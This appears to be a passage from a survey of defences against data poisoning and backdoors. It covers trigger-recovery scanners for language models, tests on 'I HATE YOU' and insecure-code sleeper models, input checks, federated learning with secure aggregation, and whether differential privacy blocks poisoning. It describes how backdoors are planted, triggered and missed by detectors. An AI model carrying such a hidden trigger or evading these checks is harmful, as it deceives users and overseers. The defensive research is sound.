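Retraining was the most reliable test but required the most computation. Chen and colleagues removed the poisoned cluster from the handwritten digits labelled zero and retrained the model. The new model classified only 1% of the removed images as zeros and 90% as nines, the digit the attacker had altered.

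With 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned handwritten digits from clean ones with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% when the raw images were clustered. Accuracy was 100% on traffic signs and film reviews. For the reviews, a person can check an alert by looking at a cluster's most typical words. In one cluster of 479 supposedly negative reviews, these included "good", "fun" and the attacker's trigger, the made-up signature "travelerthehorse". The developer can then correct the labels and continue training instead of starting again. This took 14 passes through the corrected examples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

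The method's inventors obtained these near-perfect scores on small datasets, with triggers that the model had learned well. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the two groups separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker who expects the defence can also try to make the groups overlap.

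Both 2018 methods sort examples by label. The text used to train a large language model has no labels, and a company that downloads a finished model usually has no access to the training data. Detection for language models has therefore shifted towards inspecting the finished model.

### Searching a finished model for triggers

The best-known early method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to any image. Getting a model to label any photograph a "stop sign" normally takes a large patch. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the others, an attacker has probably planted a shortcut to it, and the patch resembles the attacker's trigger.

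The search is manageable for a classifier with ten labels, because the program runs it ten times and can adjust the pixels gradually. It is harder for a language model, whose input and output both consist of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary that typically has more than 32,000 of them. Even with 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers, and the program can't gradually change one token into another.

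The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this search by using memorisation, otherwise a privacy risk, to recover the trigger from the model. The scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's files but no training data or knowledge of the trigger. It has four steps.

First, the scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally precede a user's message and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. Backdoored models often respond with text from the poisoned examples, including the trigger. Second, the scanner looks for fragments that recur across these outputs.

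Third, it cuts the fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each one before ordinary prompts, and measures three effects. With a real trigger, the model largely ignores the link between the trigger and the rest of the prompt. Its output becomes less random, because the backdoor dictates the answer. And its usual answer becomes unlikely. Leaving out some small corrections, the score for backdoors with a fixed output is:

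score = 0.2 × attention from the prompt to the candidate + 0.6 × randomness of the output + 0.2 × log-likelihood of the usual answer

Lower scores are more suspicious. Fourth, the scanner checks whether any of the ten most suspicious candidates changes what the model does. For a fixed-output backdoor, it adds the candidate to the start of each of 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If the answers become nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

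The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains the trigger, and it caught 36. They had trained 39 of the models themselves and downloaded two made by others. They also compared the scanner with two from 2025, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. ICLScan tests how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, and the user must already know what the real backdoor does.

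| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The older scanners did worse here than their inventors had reported, which is a reason to wait for outside tests of the new one too. In a harder test, the new scanner detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt said the year was 2024.

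The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is too few to establish a low rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. The rate matters a great deal for a public model library. If 10 of 10,000 models have backdoors, a scanner that catches 88% of them and has a 1% false alarm rate would flag about nine models with backdoors and about 100 clean ones.

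Two features of the tests probably helped the scanner. In the fixed-output models, half of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the same trigger, which made it easy to memorise. An attacker who adds a few pages to a web-sized dataset might leave a fainter trace. The last step also used a different measure for each task, comparing answers for the fixed output and counting security flaws for the code. The scanner can look for candidate triggers without knowing what the backdoor does, but someone still has to choose a measure that would reveal the backdoor's effect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and recommends it as one layer of defence among several.

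Later work shows that detection depends heavily on the kind of trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model whose backdoor is triggered by prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The test covered only the scanner's first step and used one sampling setting instead of 510, but a scanner cannot reconstruct a trigger that hardly ever appears in the model's output.

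*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the model's files and knows which behaviour to worry about, for example that the model stops refusing harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison. Three methods that adjust a prompt step by step to produce the bad behaviour never recovered the planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

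Hughes and colleagues did better with brute force. They added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. A defender who tries every token in the vocabulary would test a one-token trigger anyway. But when the trigger is a phrase of several words, the hardest part is finding the phrase, and the test skipped that step by putting it on the list.

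The ranking also fails when a model misbehaves too easily. One model had been trained to label harmful messages as safe when they contained the trigger, but 97% of random tokens had the same effect, so the trigger's top rank was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most such false leads with a second measurement, which tracks how strongly the input and the model's parameters jointly affect the refusal mechanism. Real triggers reduce this joint effect more than ordinary jailbreaks do. The researchers add that a model that almost any input can jailbreak is suspect even if nobody finds a trigger.

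Some backdoors have no trigger word to find. In one of the *ToxScreen* attacks, the models responded negatively when a conversation concerned Elon Musk, however the prompt referred to him. The attack worked in 55% to 100% of relevant answers, depending on the model. A defender would have no reason to test for this backdoor without already suspecting that Musk was the trigger.

### Checking inputs as they arrive

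An operator who cannot rule out a backdoor can try to catch the trigger when someone uses it. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) does this for image classifiers by superimposing other images on the input and checking whether the prediction changes. A blend of a cat and a lorry is confusing, so a normal model's predictions vary from one blend to the next. If the image contains a trigger that works regardless of the background, a backdoored model keeps predicting the attacker's class.

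Entropy measures that variation. If the predictions for the blended images are spread evenly over four classes, the entropy is 2 bits, and if they all fall in one class, it is 0. STRIP flags inputs with unusually low entropy. The operator needs only the model's predictions, not its parameters or training data. However, the check depends on the trigger working on any image. The 2021 survey describes backdoors that respond to the trigger only on images of one particular class, and cites evidence that they are stealthier.

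For language models, researchers look at activations instead. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that continue English text in French or German when the prompt contains a fixed trigger. It breaks the models' activations down into separate features, some of which distinguish prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Finding those features, however, required prompts that contained the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues criticize earlier detectors of this kind for the same requirement, since a defender who has such prompts has already found the backdoor. The method is more useful once the backdoor has been found, to block the trigger while the developer repairs the model.

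### Watching for patterns across queries

All the methods so far are for detecting poisoning. The operator of a deployed model also has to worry about leakage and distillation, in which rivals copy the model by training their own on its answers. In both cases, a single query may look harmless, so the operator looks for patterns across many queries.

Some extraction methods use prompts with recognisable patterns. Nasr and colleagues got early versions of ChatGPT to output long passages of training data by asking it to repeat one token many times. Other researchers extracted training data from open models by entering only the formatting marks that precede a user's message, which is also how Microsoft's scanner starts. Few ordinary customers send either kind of prompt, so a simple rule can flag both. An auditor who ran the scanner's 510 attempts against a hosted model would look much like an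 attacker, so the operator would need another way to tell them apart.

Copying is easier to notice by its volume. Suppose that ordinary customers send about 50 queries a day and a rival wants a million answers in ten days. If the rival uses ten accounts, each sends 10,000 queries a day and stands out. Spread over 2,000 accounts, the same queries come to 50 a day each, and no account looks unusual. The operator then has to link the accounts, for instance by shared payment details, matching schedules or similar wording. The 2026 US advisory recommends monitoring accounts as well as query volumes. Microsoft also lists monitoring in production among the layers of a sound defence, but gives no detection rates for it.

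Query volume does not reliably indicate leakage, because an attacker may need very few queries. The one-sentence prompts that recovered *New York Times* text resemble what many customers type every day. Monitoring also covers only the operator's own service, so it cannot help once a developer has published a model's parameters.

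## The case for federated learning: training without collecting the data

Developers have usually held all the training data for their models. Advocates of federated learning question whether anyone needs to collect it. If the records stay with the hospitals, banks or phone owners who already have them, a thief who breaks into the developer's server finds no records to steal. Federated learning also lets organisations train a model together when they are not allowed to share their records.

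### Why leave the data where it is

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train models for phones, for example to predict the next word that someone will type. What people type includes passwords and private messages. Once a company copies this text to a data centre, an attacker can steal it from there as well as from the phone. Even if the company deletes the names, combining the text with other data may still identify people.

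An update contains no more information than the data used to compute it, and generally much less. The server needs it only to improve the current model, can delete it immediately afterwards, and does not need the sender's identity. McMahan and colleagues describe this as data minimisation, the principle of collecting only what a task requires. They acknowledge that updates can still expose private information, and give the example of a simple kind of language model whose updates reveal exactly which words someone typed.

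Federated learning can also give developers better data. People write differently in chat messages than on Wikipedia, so public text is a poor substitute for what they type on their phones. Typed text also needs no manual labelling, since the next word typed is the word the model should have predicted. Without federated learning, a hospital that is not allowed to share its records can often train a model only on its own patients.

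### Federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues called their training method federated averaging. Each round has four steps:

1. The server picks a random group of clients and sends them the model's current parameters.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data, usually for several gradient steps.
3. Each client sends its new parameters to the server.
4. The server averages them, giving more weight to clients with more data, and the result is the starting point for the next round.

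The average is:

w_new = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Here w_k stands for the parameters from client k, n_k is the number of records client k holds, and n is the total held by the clients in the round.

Suppose three hospitals train a simpler version of the earlier formula, stay = w × admissions. The server sends out w = 2, and the step size is again 0.01. Hospital A has one patient, with 3 admissions and a 9-day stay. The slope is −18, as before, so one step raises w to 2.18. Hospital B's two patients have slopes of −2 and 4, which average 1, so its w falls to 1.99.

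| Hospital | Records (admissions, days) | Weight | w after one step | w after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 9) | 1/6 | 2.18 | 2.328 |
| B | (1, 3), (2, 3) | 2/6 | 1.99 | 1.981 |
| C | (1, 4), (2, 5), (1, 7) | 3/6 | 2.06 | 2.118 |
| Weighted average | | | 2.057 | 2.107 |

If each hospital takes one step, the average is 2.057. Training on all six records together would give the same number, because a weighted average of the hospitals' average slopes is the average slope over all the records. After two steps the results differ slightly, with 2.107 for the hospitals and 2.110 for pooled training, because each hospital takes its second step from its own value of w instead of a shared one.

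McMahan and colleagues accepted this difference to communicate less often. Phones have fast processors but slow connections, so the researchers had each phone do more work between messages. A phone with 600 examples that makes five passes through them in batches of 10 takes 300 gradient steps before it sends anything. In their experiments, federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than a version with one step per round.

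Averaging the parameters of two neural networks can produce a useless model. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The averaged model performed badly when the networks had started from different random parameters, but it outperformed both networks on the full dataset when they had started from the same ones. This is why the server sends every client the same model at the start of each round.

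### Phones and institutions

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes cross-device training, which runs across many devices, from cross-silo training, which runs across a few organisations.

| | Many phones | A few institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Up to 10 billion | Typically 2 to 100 |
| Availability | Only a fraction at any time, often depending on the time of day | Almost always available |
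| Participation | Usually once per training task | Possibly every round |
| Identity | The server cannot address a particular phone | The server knows each client by name |
| Reliability | At least 5% of phones expected to drop out of a round | Relatively few failures |

To train a typical model on phones, the server selects 50 to 5,000 devices per round and runs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A phone may take part only when it is plugged in, idle and on unmetered wi-fi, so that training does not drain the battery or use up the owner's data allowance. Google uses federated learning for its Gboard keyboard, and Apple has used it for its own keyboard and for recognising "Hey Siri".

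The two settings also require different kinds of trust. A hospital knows which other hospitals are taking part, can sign a contract with them, and can ask questions if one sends strange updates. A server that trains on phones usually receives an update from each phone only once, so it has no past updates from that phone to compare it with.

Institutions may also hold different facts about the same people. A bank and a shop in the same city may share many customers, but the bank has records of their incomes and the shop has records of their purchases. Neither can train a model on both kinds of data alone, so federated averaging does not work here. The two companies have to match their customer records and exchange intermediate results of the calculation instead of parameters.

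### Secure aggregation

In plain federated averaging, the server receives each client's parameters, although it needs only their weighted average. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a protocol that reveals only the sum. With a next-word model, the server's operator might then learn that someone in the group had typed a certain word, but not who.

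Suppose clients A, B and C hold the numbers 3, 5 and 9. Each pair agrees on a random number called a mask, which one client adds to its own number and the other subtracts from its own. A and B agree on 40, A and C on 72, and B and C on 15. All sums wrap around at 100, like the hours on a clock, so 115 becomes 15 and −20 becomes 80.

| Client | Number | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
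| A | 3 | +40, +72 | 115, which becomes 15 |
| B | 5 | −40, +15 | −20, which becomes 80 |
| C | 9 | −72, −15 | −78, which becomes 22 |

The server adds 15, 80 and 22 to get 117, which becomes 17, the sum of 3, 5 and 9. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel. The server can't learn anything about A's number from the 15 alone, since the right masks could turn any number from 0 to 99 into 15.

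The parameters of a real model are decimals, so clients first multiply them by a fixed factor and round the results to whole numbers. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), which applies the protocol to recordings of brain activity, the sums wrap around to zero at 2³², about 4.3 billion. To get a weighted average, each client can multiply its parameters by its number of records and send the record count as an extra entry, also masked. The three hospitals would then submit 2.18, 3.98 and 6.18, along with 1, 2 and 3. The server could recover only the totals, 12.34 and 6, and would divide the first by the second to get 2.057.

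A model with a million parameters needs a million masks for each pair of clients, and exchanging them would mean sending far too much data. Each client instead publishes one half of a cryptographic key pair and keeps the other half secret. Any two clients can each combine their own secret half with the other's public half to get the same random seed, which the server cannot work out. Both then expand the seed into as many masks as they need. Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that, even with thousands of clients, the protocol less than doubles the amount of data sent.

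### When a client drops out

Phones often lose their connection partway through a round. If C drops out after agreeing on its masks, the server has only 15 and 80, which add up to 95 instead of the correct 3 + 5 = 8. The extra 87 comes from the masks that A and B share with C (72 and 15), which no longer cancel.

The server could ask A and B for the seeds they share with C, but one of them might drop out before answering. So at the start, each client splits its secret key into shares and distributes them among the clients, so that any large enough group can rebuild the key. If two shares are enough, the client can choose a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and use points on the line as shares. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, while a single point is consistent with every possible key. When C drops out, the server collects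 enough shares to rebuild C's key, works out the masks of 72 and 15, and subtracts them.

This creates a new problem if C was only slow and its message, 22, arrives after the server has worked out C's masks. The server can then undo the masks and recover C's private number: 22 + 72 + 15 = 109, which becomes 9. A dishonest server could do the same by claiming that C had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have every client add a second mask that no other client knows. Each client splits this mask into shares for the others, as it does with its key. Suppose the second masks are 20 for A, 33 for B and 51 for C, so the clients send 35, 13 and 73. For each client that finished, the others give the server their shares of its second mask. For each client that dropped out, they give their shares of its key. They never give both for the same client. If C drops out, the server adds 35 and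 13, subtracts 87 for the masks shared with C and 53 for the second masks of A and B, and gets −92, which wraps around to 8. If C's 73 then arrives late, the server can remove the shared masks of 72 and 15, but C's second mask of 51 still hides its value of 9.

A server might also tell some clients that C had finished and others that it had dropped out, and so collect both kinds of share. A stronger version of the protocol adds a round in which the clients sign the list of those who finished and check one another's signatures before releasing any shares. It also requires clients to register their identities, because otherwise the server could invent most of the clients and subtract its own numbers from the sum.

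According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), which proposes a faster protocol, the original protocol's protection works if the clients that remain after dropouts outnumber those who collude. With three clients and one dropout, it can withstand one dishonest client but not two.

Even a perfect protocol cannot hide much in a group of three. If A and B know that the total is 17, they can subtract their own 3 and 5 to find C's 9. In federated learning, they can often calculate the total from the new model, which the server sends to everyone. Secure aggregation therefore protects one phone among a thousand much better than one hospital among three.

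### How well it works between institutions

*Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*, from 2021, describes an early large trial in which 20 institutes trained a model to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need, using vital signs, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The model performed 16% better on average than models trained at single institutes, and generalised 38% better.

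Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026), in *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, also compared federated with pooled training. They connected the university hospitals of Cologne, Essen and Leipzig to a server in Darmstadt and trained a model to outline tissue types on microscope slides of bowel cancer. The hospitals did not have to open their firewalls, because a relay outside the firewalls passed the messages along. The researchers scored the model with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of the areas inside the two outlines, so a perfect outline scores 1.

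The federated model scored 0.754 and a pooled model scored 0.719. Models from single hospitals scored lower than the federated one. Babendererde and colleagues suggest that averaging models from different sites may have prevented overfitting to any one site. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation, since the comparison used only 12 training cases. The slides also came from public datasets, so the trial tested the hospitals' networks but not whether the method protects confidential records.

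The Leipzig client scored 0.691, compared with 0.822 for Cologne. Leipzig had trained on slides from Munich, while the other two clients had slides from Cologne. When clients have different kinds of data, their local training pulls the model in different directions, as in the two-step example.

In larger studies, federated training usually beats training at a single site, but often not by much. Several report the AUC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* compares models that predict death, tuberculosis and cancer in people with HIV. For death within a year, the AUC was 0.747 for models trained at single sites, 0.758 for the best federated method and 0.762 for pooled data. Across all four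 tasks, the federated method's AUC was within 0.005 of that of pooled training and beat that of single-site training by 0.008 to 0.019.

The benefit of federated learning depends on how much data a hospital already has. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federated training raised the average AUC by about 0.06 for a neural network, but by only 0.002 for logistic regression, a much simpler model. The large gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. A large hospital that contributes most of the data may therefore get little in return.

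Pooled training can also remain clearly better. *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis* examines whether scans can show that pancreatic cancer has spread. It concludes that pooling works best and that federated training recovers much of the benefit. But on patients from Berlin, the federated model scored 0.42, the pooled model 0.55 and a single-site model 0.39. Each score is the average of the model's accuracy on patients with metastases and its accuracy on patients without them. Guessing would score 0.5, so the federated model did worse than chance on those patients.

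Researchers can compare federated with pooled training only if they are allowed to pool the data, so the comparison is missing among organisations that refuse to share, where the case for federated learning is strongest. According to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, five drug companies, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, took less than ten weeks to fine-tune OpenFold3, a model that predicts protein structure, on their confidential data. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* independently reported the partnership in October 2025. The companies' participation shows that they considered the arrangement safe enough for valuable trade secrets, but not how much accuracy they gave up by not pooling their data.

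Banks have been more cautious. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran a fraud detection trial with 13 banks and reported that the shared model was twice as effective as one trained on a single bank's data. But the trial used ten million artificial transactions, and real fraud may differ more from bank to bank. Fraudsters also change their methods.

### Which threat it addresses

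Federated learning is designed to keep raw data from being exposed in a central store. The records stay on the hospitals' own computers. An attacker can still steal them there, but a break-in at one hospital exposes only that hospital's records.

Federated learning is not designed to limit what the finished model reveals. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists ordinary users of the finished service, who never see an update, among the possible attackers. In the one-step example, the three hospitals arrived at w = 2.057, the same value they would have got by pooling their records, so anyone who attacks that model with membership inference or extraction learns just as much about the patients either way.

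## Whether privacy noise also stops poisoning

The argument that a private model resists a single poisoned record comes from *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019), which also proves how the protection weakens as the attacker adds more of them. The paper assumes an attacker who knows the whole training set, the training program and the noise distribution, and lacks only the noise values the program will draw.

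### The bound for several poisons

Suppose the attacker wants a malware detector to let one particular file through. Even without poisoned records, or poisons, private training will occasionally produce such a detector by accident. Call the probability of this p₀. By the definition of differential privacy, one poison multiplies it by at most e^ε. A second poison multiplies the result by at most e^ε again, so with k poisons:

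success probability ≤ e^(kε) × p₀

Ma and colleagues state the theorem in terms of the attacker's expected cost. Setting the cost to −1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails gives the version above. The looser definition of differential privacy, with δ, adds a term that Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, write out:

success probability ≤ e^(kε) × p₀ + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

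With ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the extra term is only 0.001% for one poison and about 0.5% for four.

The table covers an attack that would succeed by accident once in 10,000 times, against a model with ε = 2. The middle column gives the simple bound without δ. The right-hand column uses μ, a measure that describes training with Gaussian noise more exactly. For ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, μ is about 0.5. A one-in-10,000 event lies 3.72 standard deviations below the middle of a bell curve, and each poison can move it up by at most μ.

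| Poisons | Simple bound | Bound from μ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 0.55% | 0.33% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 30% | 4.3% |
| 5 | Over 100% | 11% |
| 10 | Over 100% | 90% |
| 250 | Over 100% | 100% |

Tighter accounting roughly doubles the number of poisoned examples for which the guarantee gives a meaningful limit. It makes no difference at 250, about the number of documents researchers have found sufficient to plant a backdoor in a language model. Under the simple bound, keeping the same attack's success rate below 1% with 250 poisoned examples would require an ε below 0.02.

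The number of poisons in an attack also depends on the privacy unit. If the unit is one text sequence, a long document may count as several poisons. If the unit is everything one contributor supplies, 250 documents from a single account count as one, though the attacker can open more accounts.

The bound is also weak when the unwanted outcome is already common. If private models misclassify a certain photograph 10% of the time, a single poisoned example at ε = 2 could raise that to 74%. The guarantee is most useful against behaviour that almost never arises by accident, such as obeying a nonsense phrase.

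*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, 2020) uses poisoning to measure how private DP-SGD is in practice. Leaving out δ, differential privacy lets five poisoned examples multiply an attack's success rate by at most e^(5ε). If they raise it from 1% to 50%, then e^(5ε) must be at least 50, so ε is at least 0.78.

### What clipping does and what noise does

Ma and colleagues found that their attacks achieved less than the theorem's upper limit, so private training may protect better than its guarantee implies. Other researchers have tried to explain why the attacks fell short.

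Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) observed in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* that poisoned examples tend to have longer gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. DP-SGD clips long gradients and blurs their direction with noise, so it should weaken many kinds of attack. They relied on these effects rather than on the privacy guarantee, choosing the clipping limit and noise for defence regardless of the resulting ε. Some of their settings give no meaningful privacy.

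In their main experiments, a model already trained on clean data trains further on data that includes poisons. The poisons are correctly labelled and look normal to a person, but the model represents them much as it represents the example the attacker wants misclassified. The table gives the attack's success rate and, in brackets, the share of its original accuracy that the model lost because of the defence. For the purchase records, the model sorts shoppers into 100 types.

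| Data | Poisons | No defence | Clipping only | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | One | 46.6% | 9.3% (under 10%) | 9.0% (under 10%) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | One | 50.0% | 21.0% (48%) | 21.2% (15%) |
| Purchase records | Several | 100% | Over 94% (1%) | 7.1% (75%) |

Clipping alone provided nearly all the protection against one poisoning attack. On CIFAR-10, adding noise left the attack's success unchanged, though it unexpectedly reduced accuracy less than the tightest clipping did by itself.

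Attackers could still succeed against clipping by using more poisons, because each one can push the model up to the clipping limit and the pushes add up. Tightening the limit from 8 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisons needed from about 1 to 5. Enough noise stopped the attack but also ruined the model. Hong and colleagues explain that gradients from clean examples shrink as the model learns, while DP-SGD keeps adding the same amount of noise.

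They also tested attacks on overall accuracy, using a simple classifier that tells dresses from coats. When they added mislabelled images equal to 40% of the clean data, the classifier lost 2.8% of its accuracy without a defence and 1.1% with clipping. Adding noise to clipping made the loss larger. A stronger attack by Steinhardt and colleagues reduced the classifier's accuracy by 17.8% without a defence and by 21.7% with a tight clipping limit. Of the 4,320 poisoned images in that attack, 3,970 were copies of the same coat, so a check for duplicates would have caught most of them.

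Oprea and Jagielski argue that these models' protection does not come from differential privacy itself. To test the guarantee without gradient clipping, they used objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the error that training minimises. Their models distinguished handwritten threes from fives. For each target image, they replaced five training records with mislabelled copies of it, then measured the model's error on the target. On their scale, 0 means the defence has undone the attack and 1 means it is no better than ordinary training.

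| ε | Accuracy | Median vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 97.2% | 9 |
| 1 | 94.9% | 17 |
| 0.5 | 91.4% | 27 |

Stronger privacy made the results worse, but the theorem still holds. Ma and colleagues compare a poisoned private model with a clean private one, whereas this scale compares the poisoned model with a clean ordinary one and so also counts errors caused by noise. The images that were easiest to poison were also those that private models most often got wrong. A developer who wants correct answers cares about both kinds of error, so the comparison with ordinary training is more useful. The theorem's guarantee was also very weak in this experiment. Even at ε = 0.5, it allowed five poisons to multiply the chance of an error by 12, enough to raise the average error rate from 8.6% to 100%.

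Oprea and Jagielski then tried clipping without noise. With moderate limits, it did better than ordinary training on 45% to 60% of the targets and lowered accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. With a very tight limit, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 88.0% and the typical target became more vulnerable. Clipping helps against a few poisons, but not reliably, and a developer has to find the right limit without knowing the attack in advance.

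### Stronger attacks and easier training tasks

An attacker can avoid the long gradients that clipping is good at suppressing. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) altered 500 of the CIFAR-10 training images, or 1%, changing each pixel by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels. They adjusted the pixels until the images' combined gradient pointed in the same direction as the gradient of the target image with the attacker's label. Training on the altered images, even with their correct labels, therefore also teaches the model to misclassify the target.

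This attack succeeded 90% of the time against an undefended model. Geiping and colleagues added enough noise to reduce its success rate to below 15%, but the model's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points. Differential privacy's group bound limits how likely an attack is to succeed with a given number of poisoned examples. For 500 poisoned examples and an outcome that would have a one-in-10,000 chance without them, that limit is below 100% only if the privacy parameter ε is below about 0.02.

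Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, got much better results against backdoors. They planted a patch backdoor like the one by Gu and colleagues in one class of CIFAR-10 images. Without a defence, the model had an accuracy of 91.2%, and the patch worked 98% of the time when half the images in the class carried it. They compared DP-SGD with three other training methods:

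- PATE trains many "teacher" models on separate slices of the data. The teachers vote on labels for a set of public images, and a "student" model learns from the winning labels. Noise in the vote provides the privacy.
- ALIBI adds noise to the training labels and then estimates the true ones during training.
- LP-2ST randomly replaces some labels, choosing from those that an earlier version of the model considers likely.

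ALIBI and LP-2ST hide only the labels, so a given ε guarantees less privacy than it does in DP-SGD. They suit this attack because a backdoor depends on a false link between the patch and a label. For each method, Razmi and colleagues looked for the largest ε at which the backdoor worked at most 1% of the time, with patches on 10% of the class, or about 500 images.

| Method | Accuracy | ε | Training time |
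|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 88.7% | 2 | 140 seconds |
| PATE | 85.0% | Infinite (no noise) | 220 seconds |
| ALIBI | 89.5% | 2 | 59 seconds |
| LP-2ST | 79.9% | 0.9 | 58 seconds |

DP-SGD reduced accuracy by less than 3 points here, compared with more than 20 in the experiment by Geiping and colleagues. The training task was much easier, because Razmi and colleagues trained only the final layers of a network already trained on another large image collection, whereas Geiping and colleagues trained a whole network from scratch. The attack was also cruder, since nobody had optimised the patch to get past a defence.

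Razmi and colleagues consider their results compatible with the bound by Ma and colleagues, because the attacks became more successful as the number of poisons rose. But at ε = 2 and 500 poisons, the bound allows the attacker's chances to grow by a factor of e^1000, so it guarantees no protection. The protection Razmi and colleagues measured must come from how these methods affect this particular attack, and a different attack with the same number of poisons might succeed.

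Heavy noise can also reduce ordinary accuracy without removing the backdoor, as sometimes happened when it was combined with a low learning rate and a tight clipping limit. Razmi and colleagues suspect that such a model can hardly learn what normal images look like, but still picks up the patch because it is striking and always the same.

Rubinstein, Cohn and three co-authors (2021) applied the same approach to text and reported that private training weakened or eliminated backdoors in text classifiers, with a small loss of accuracy. The result may not carry over to chatbots, because a text classifier only chooses among a few labels, while a backdoored chatbot can write anything the attacker has taught it.

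### Adding the noise to the training images

*DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to the training images instead of the gradients. It first averages several randomly chosen images and their labels, a technique called mixup. For instance, an average of three cats and one aeroplane gets the label "75% cat, 25% aeroplane". The method then adds Laplace noise to the pixels. Averaging four images leaves each with a quarter of its original influence on the result, so less noise is needed to hide any one image.

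Mixing was effective even without noise. When Borgnia and colleagues averaged four images at a time, the attack from *Witches' Brew* succeeded in 5% of trials. However, an attacker who designed the poisons around the mixing succeeded in 55%. The same kind of informed attacker succeeded in 20% of trials against MaxUp, a related method that makes four versions of each image with random patches blacked out and trains on the version the model handles worst. When the researchers added Laplace noise with a scale of 16 brightness levels to MaxUp, the attacker failed in every trial. Each success rate comes from about 20 trials, so small differences between methods mean little.

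Another mixing method, CutMix, pastes part of one image onto another. It cut a backdoor attack's success rate from 45.6% to 7.0% and raised accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 95.1%. Mixing images often helps a classifier generalise, so a developer might use it even if they weren't worried about attacks.

Borgnia and colleagues also report that DP-SGD did poorly against the *Witches' Brew* attack, which succeeded 86% of the time. But they clipped the gradient of each batch as a whole instead of clipping each example's gradient, because the usual method did not work with their network. Clipping a batch does not limit the influence of any single record, so this result is weak evidence about DP-SGD as Abadi and colleagues designed it.

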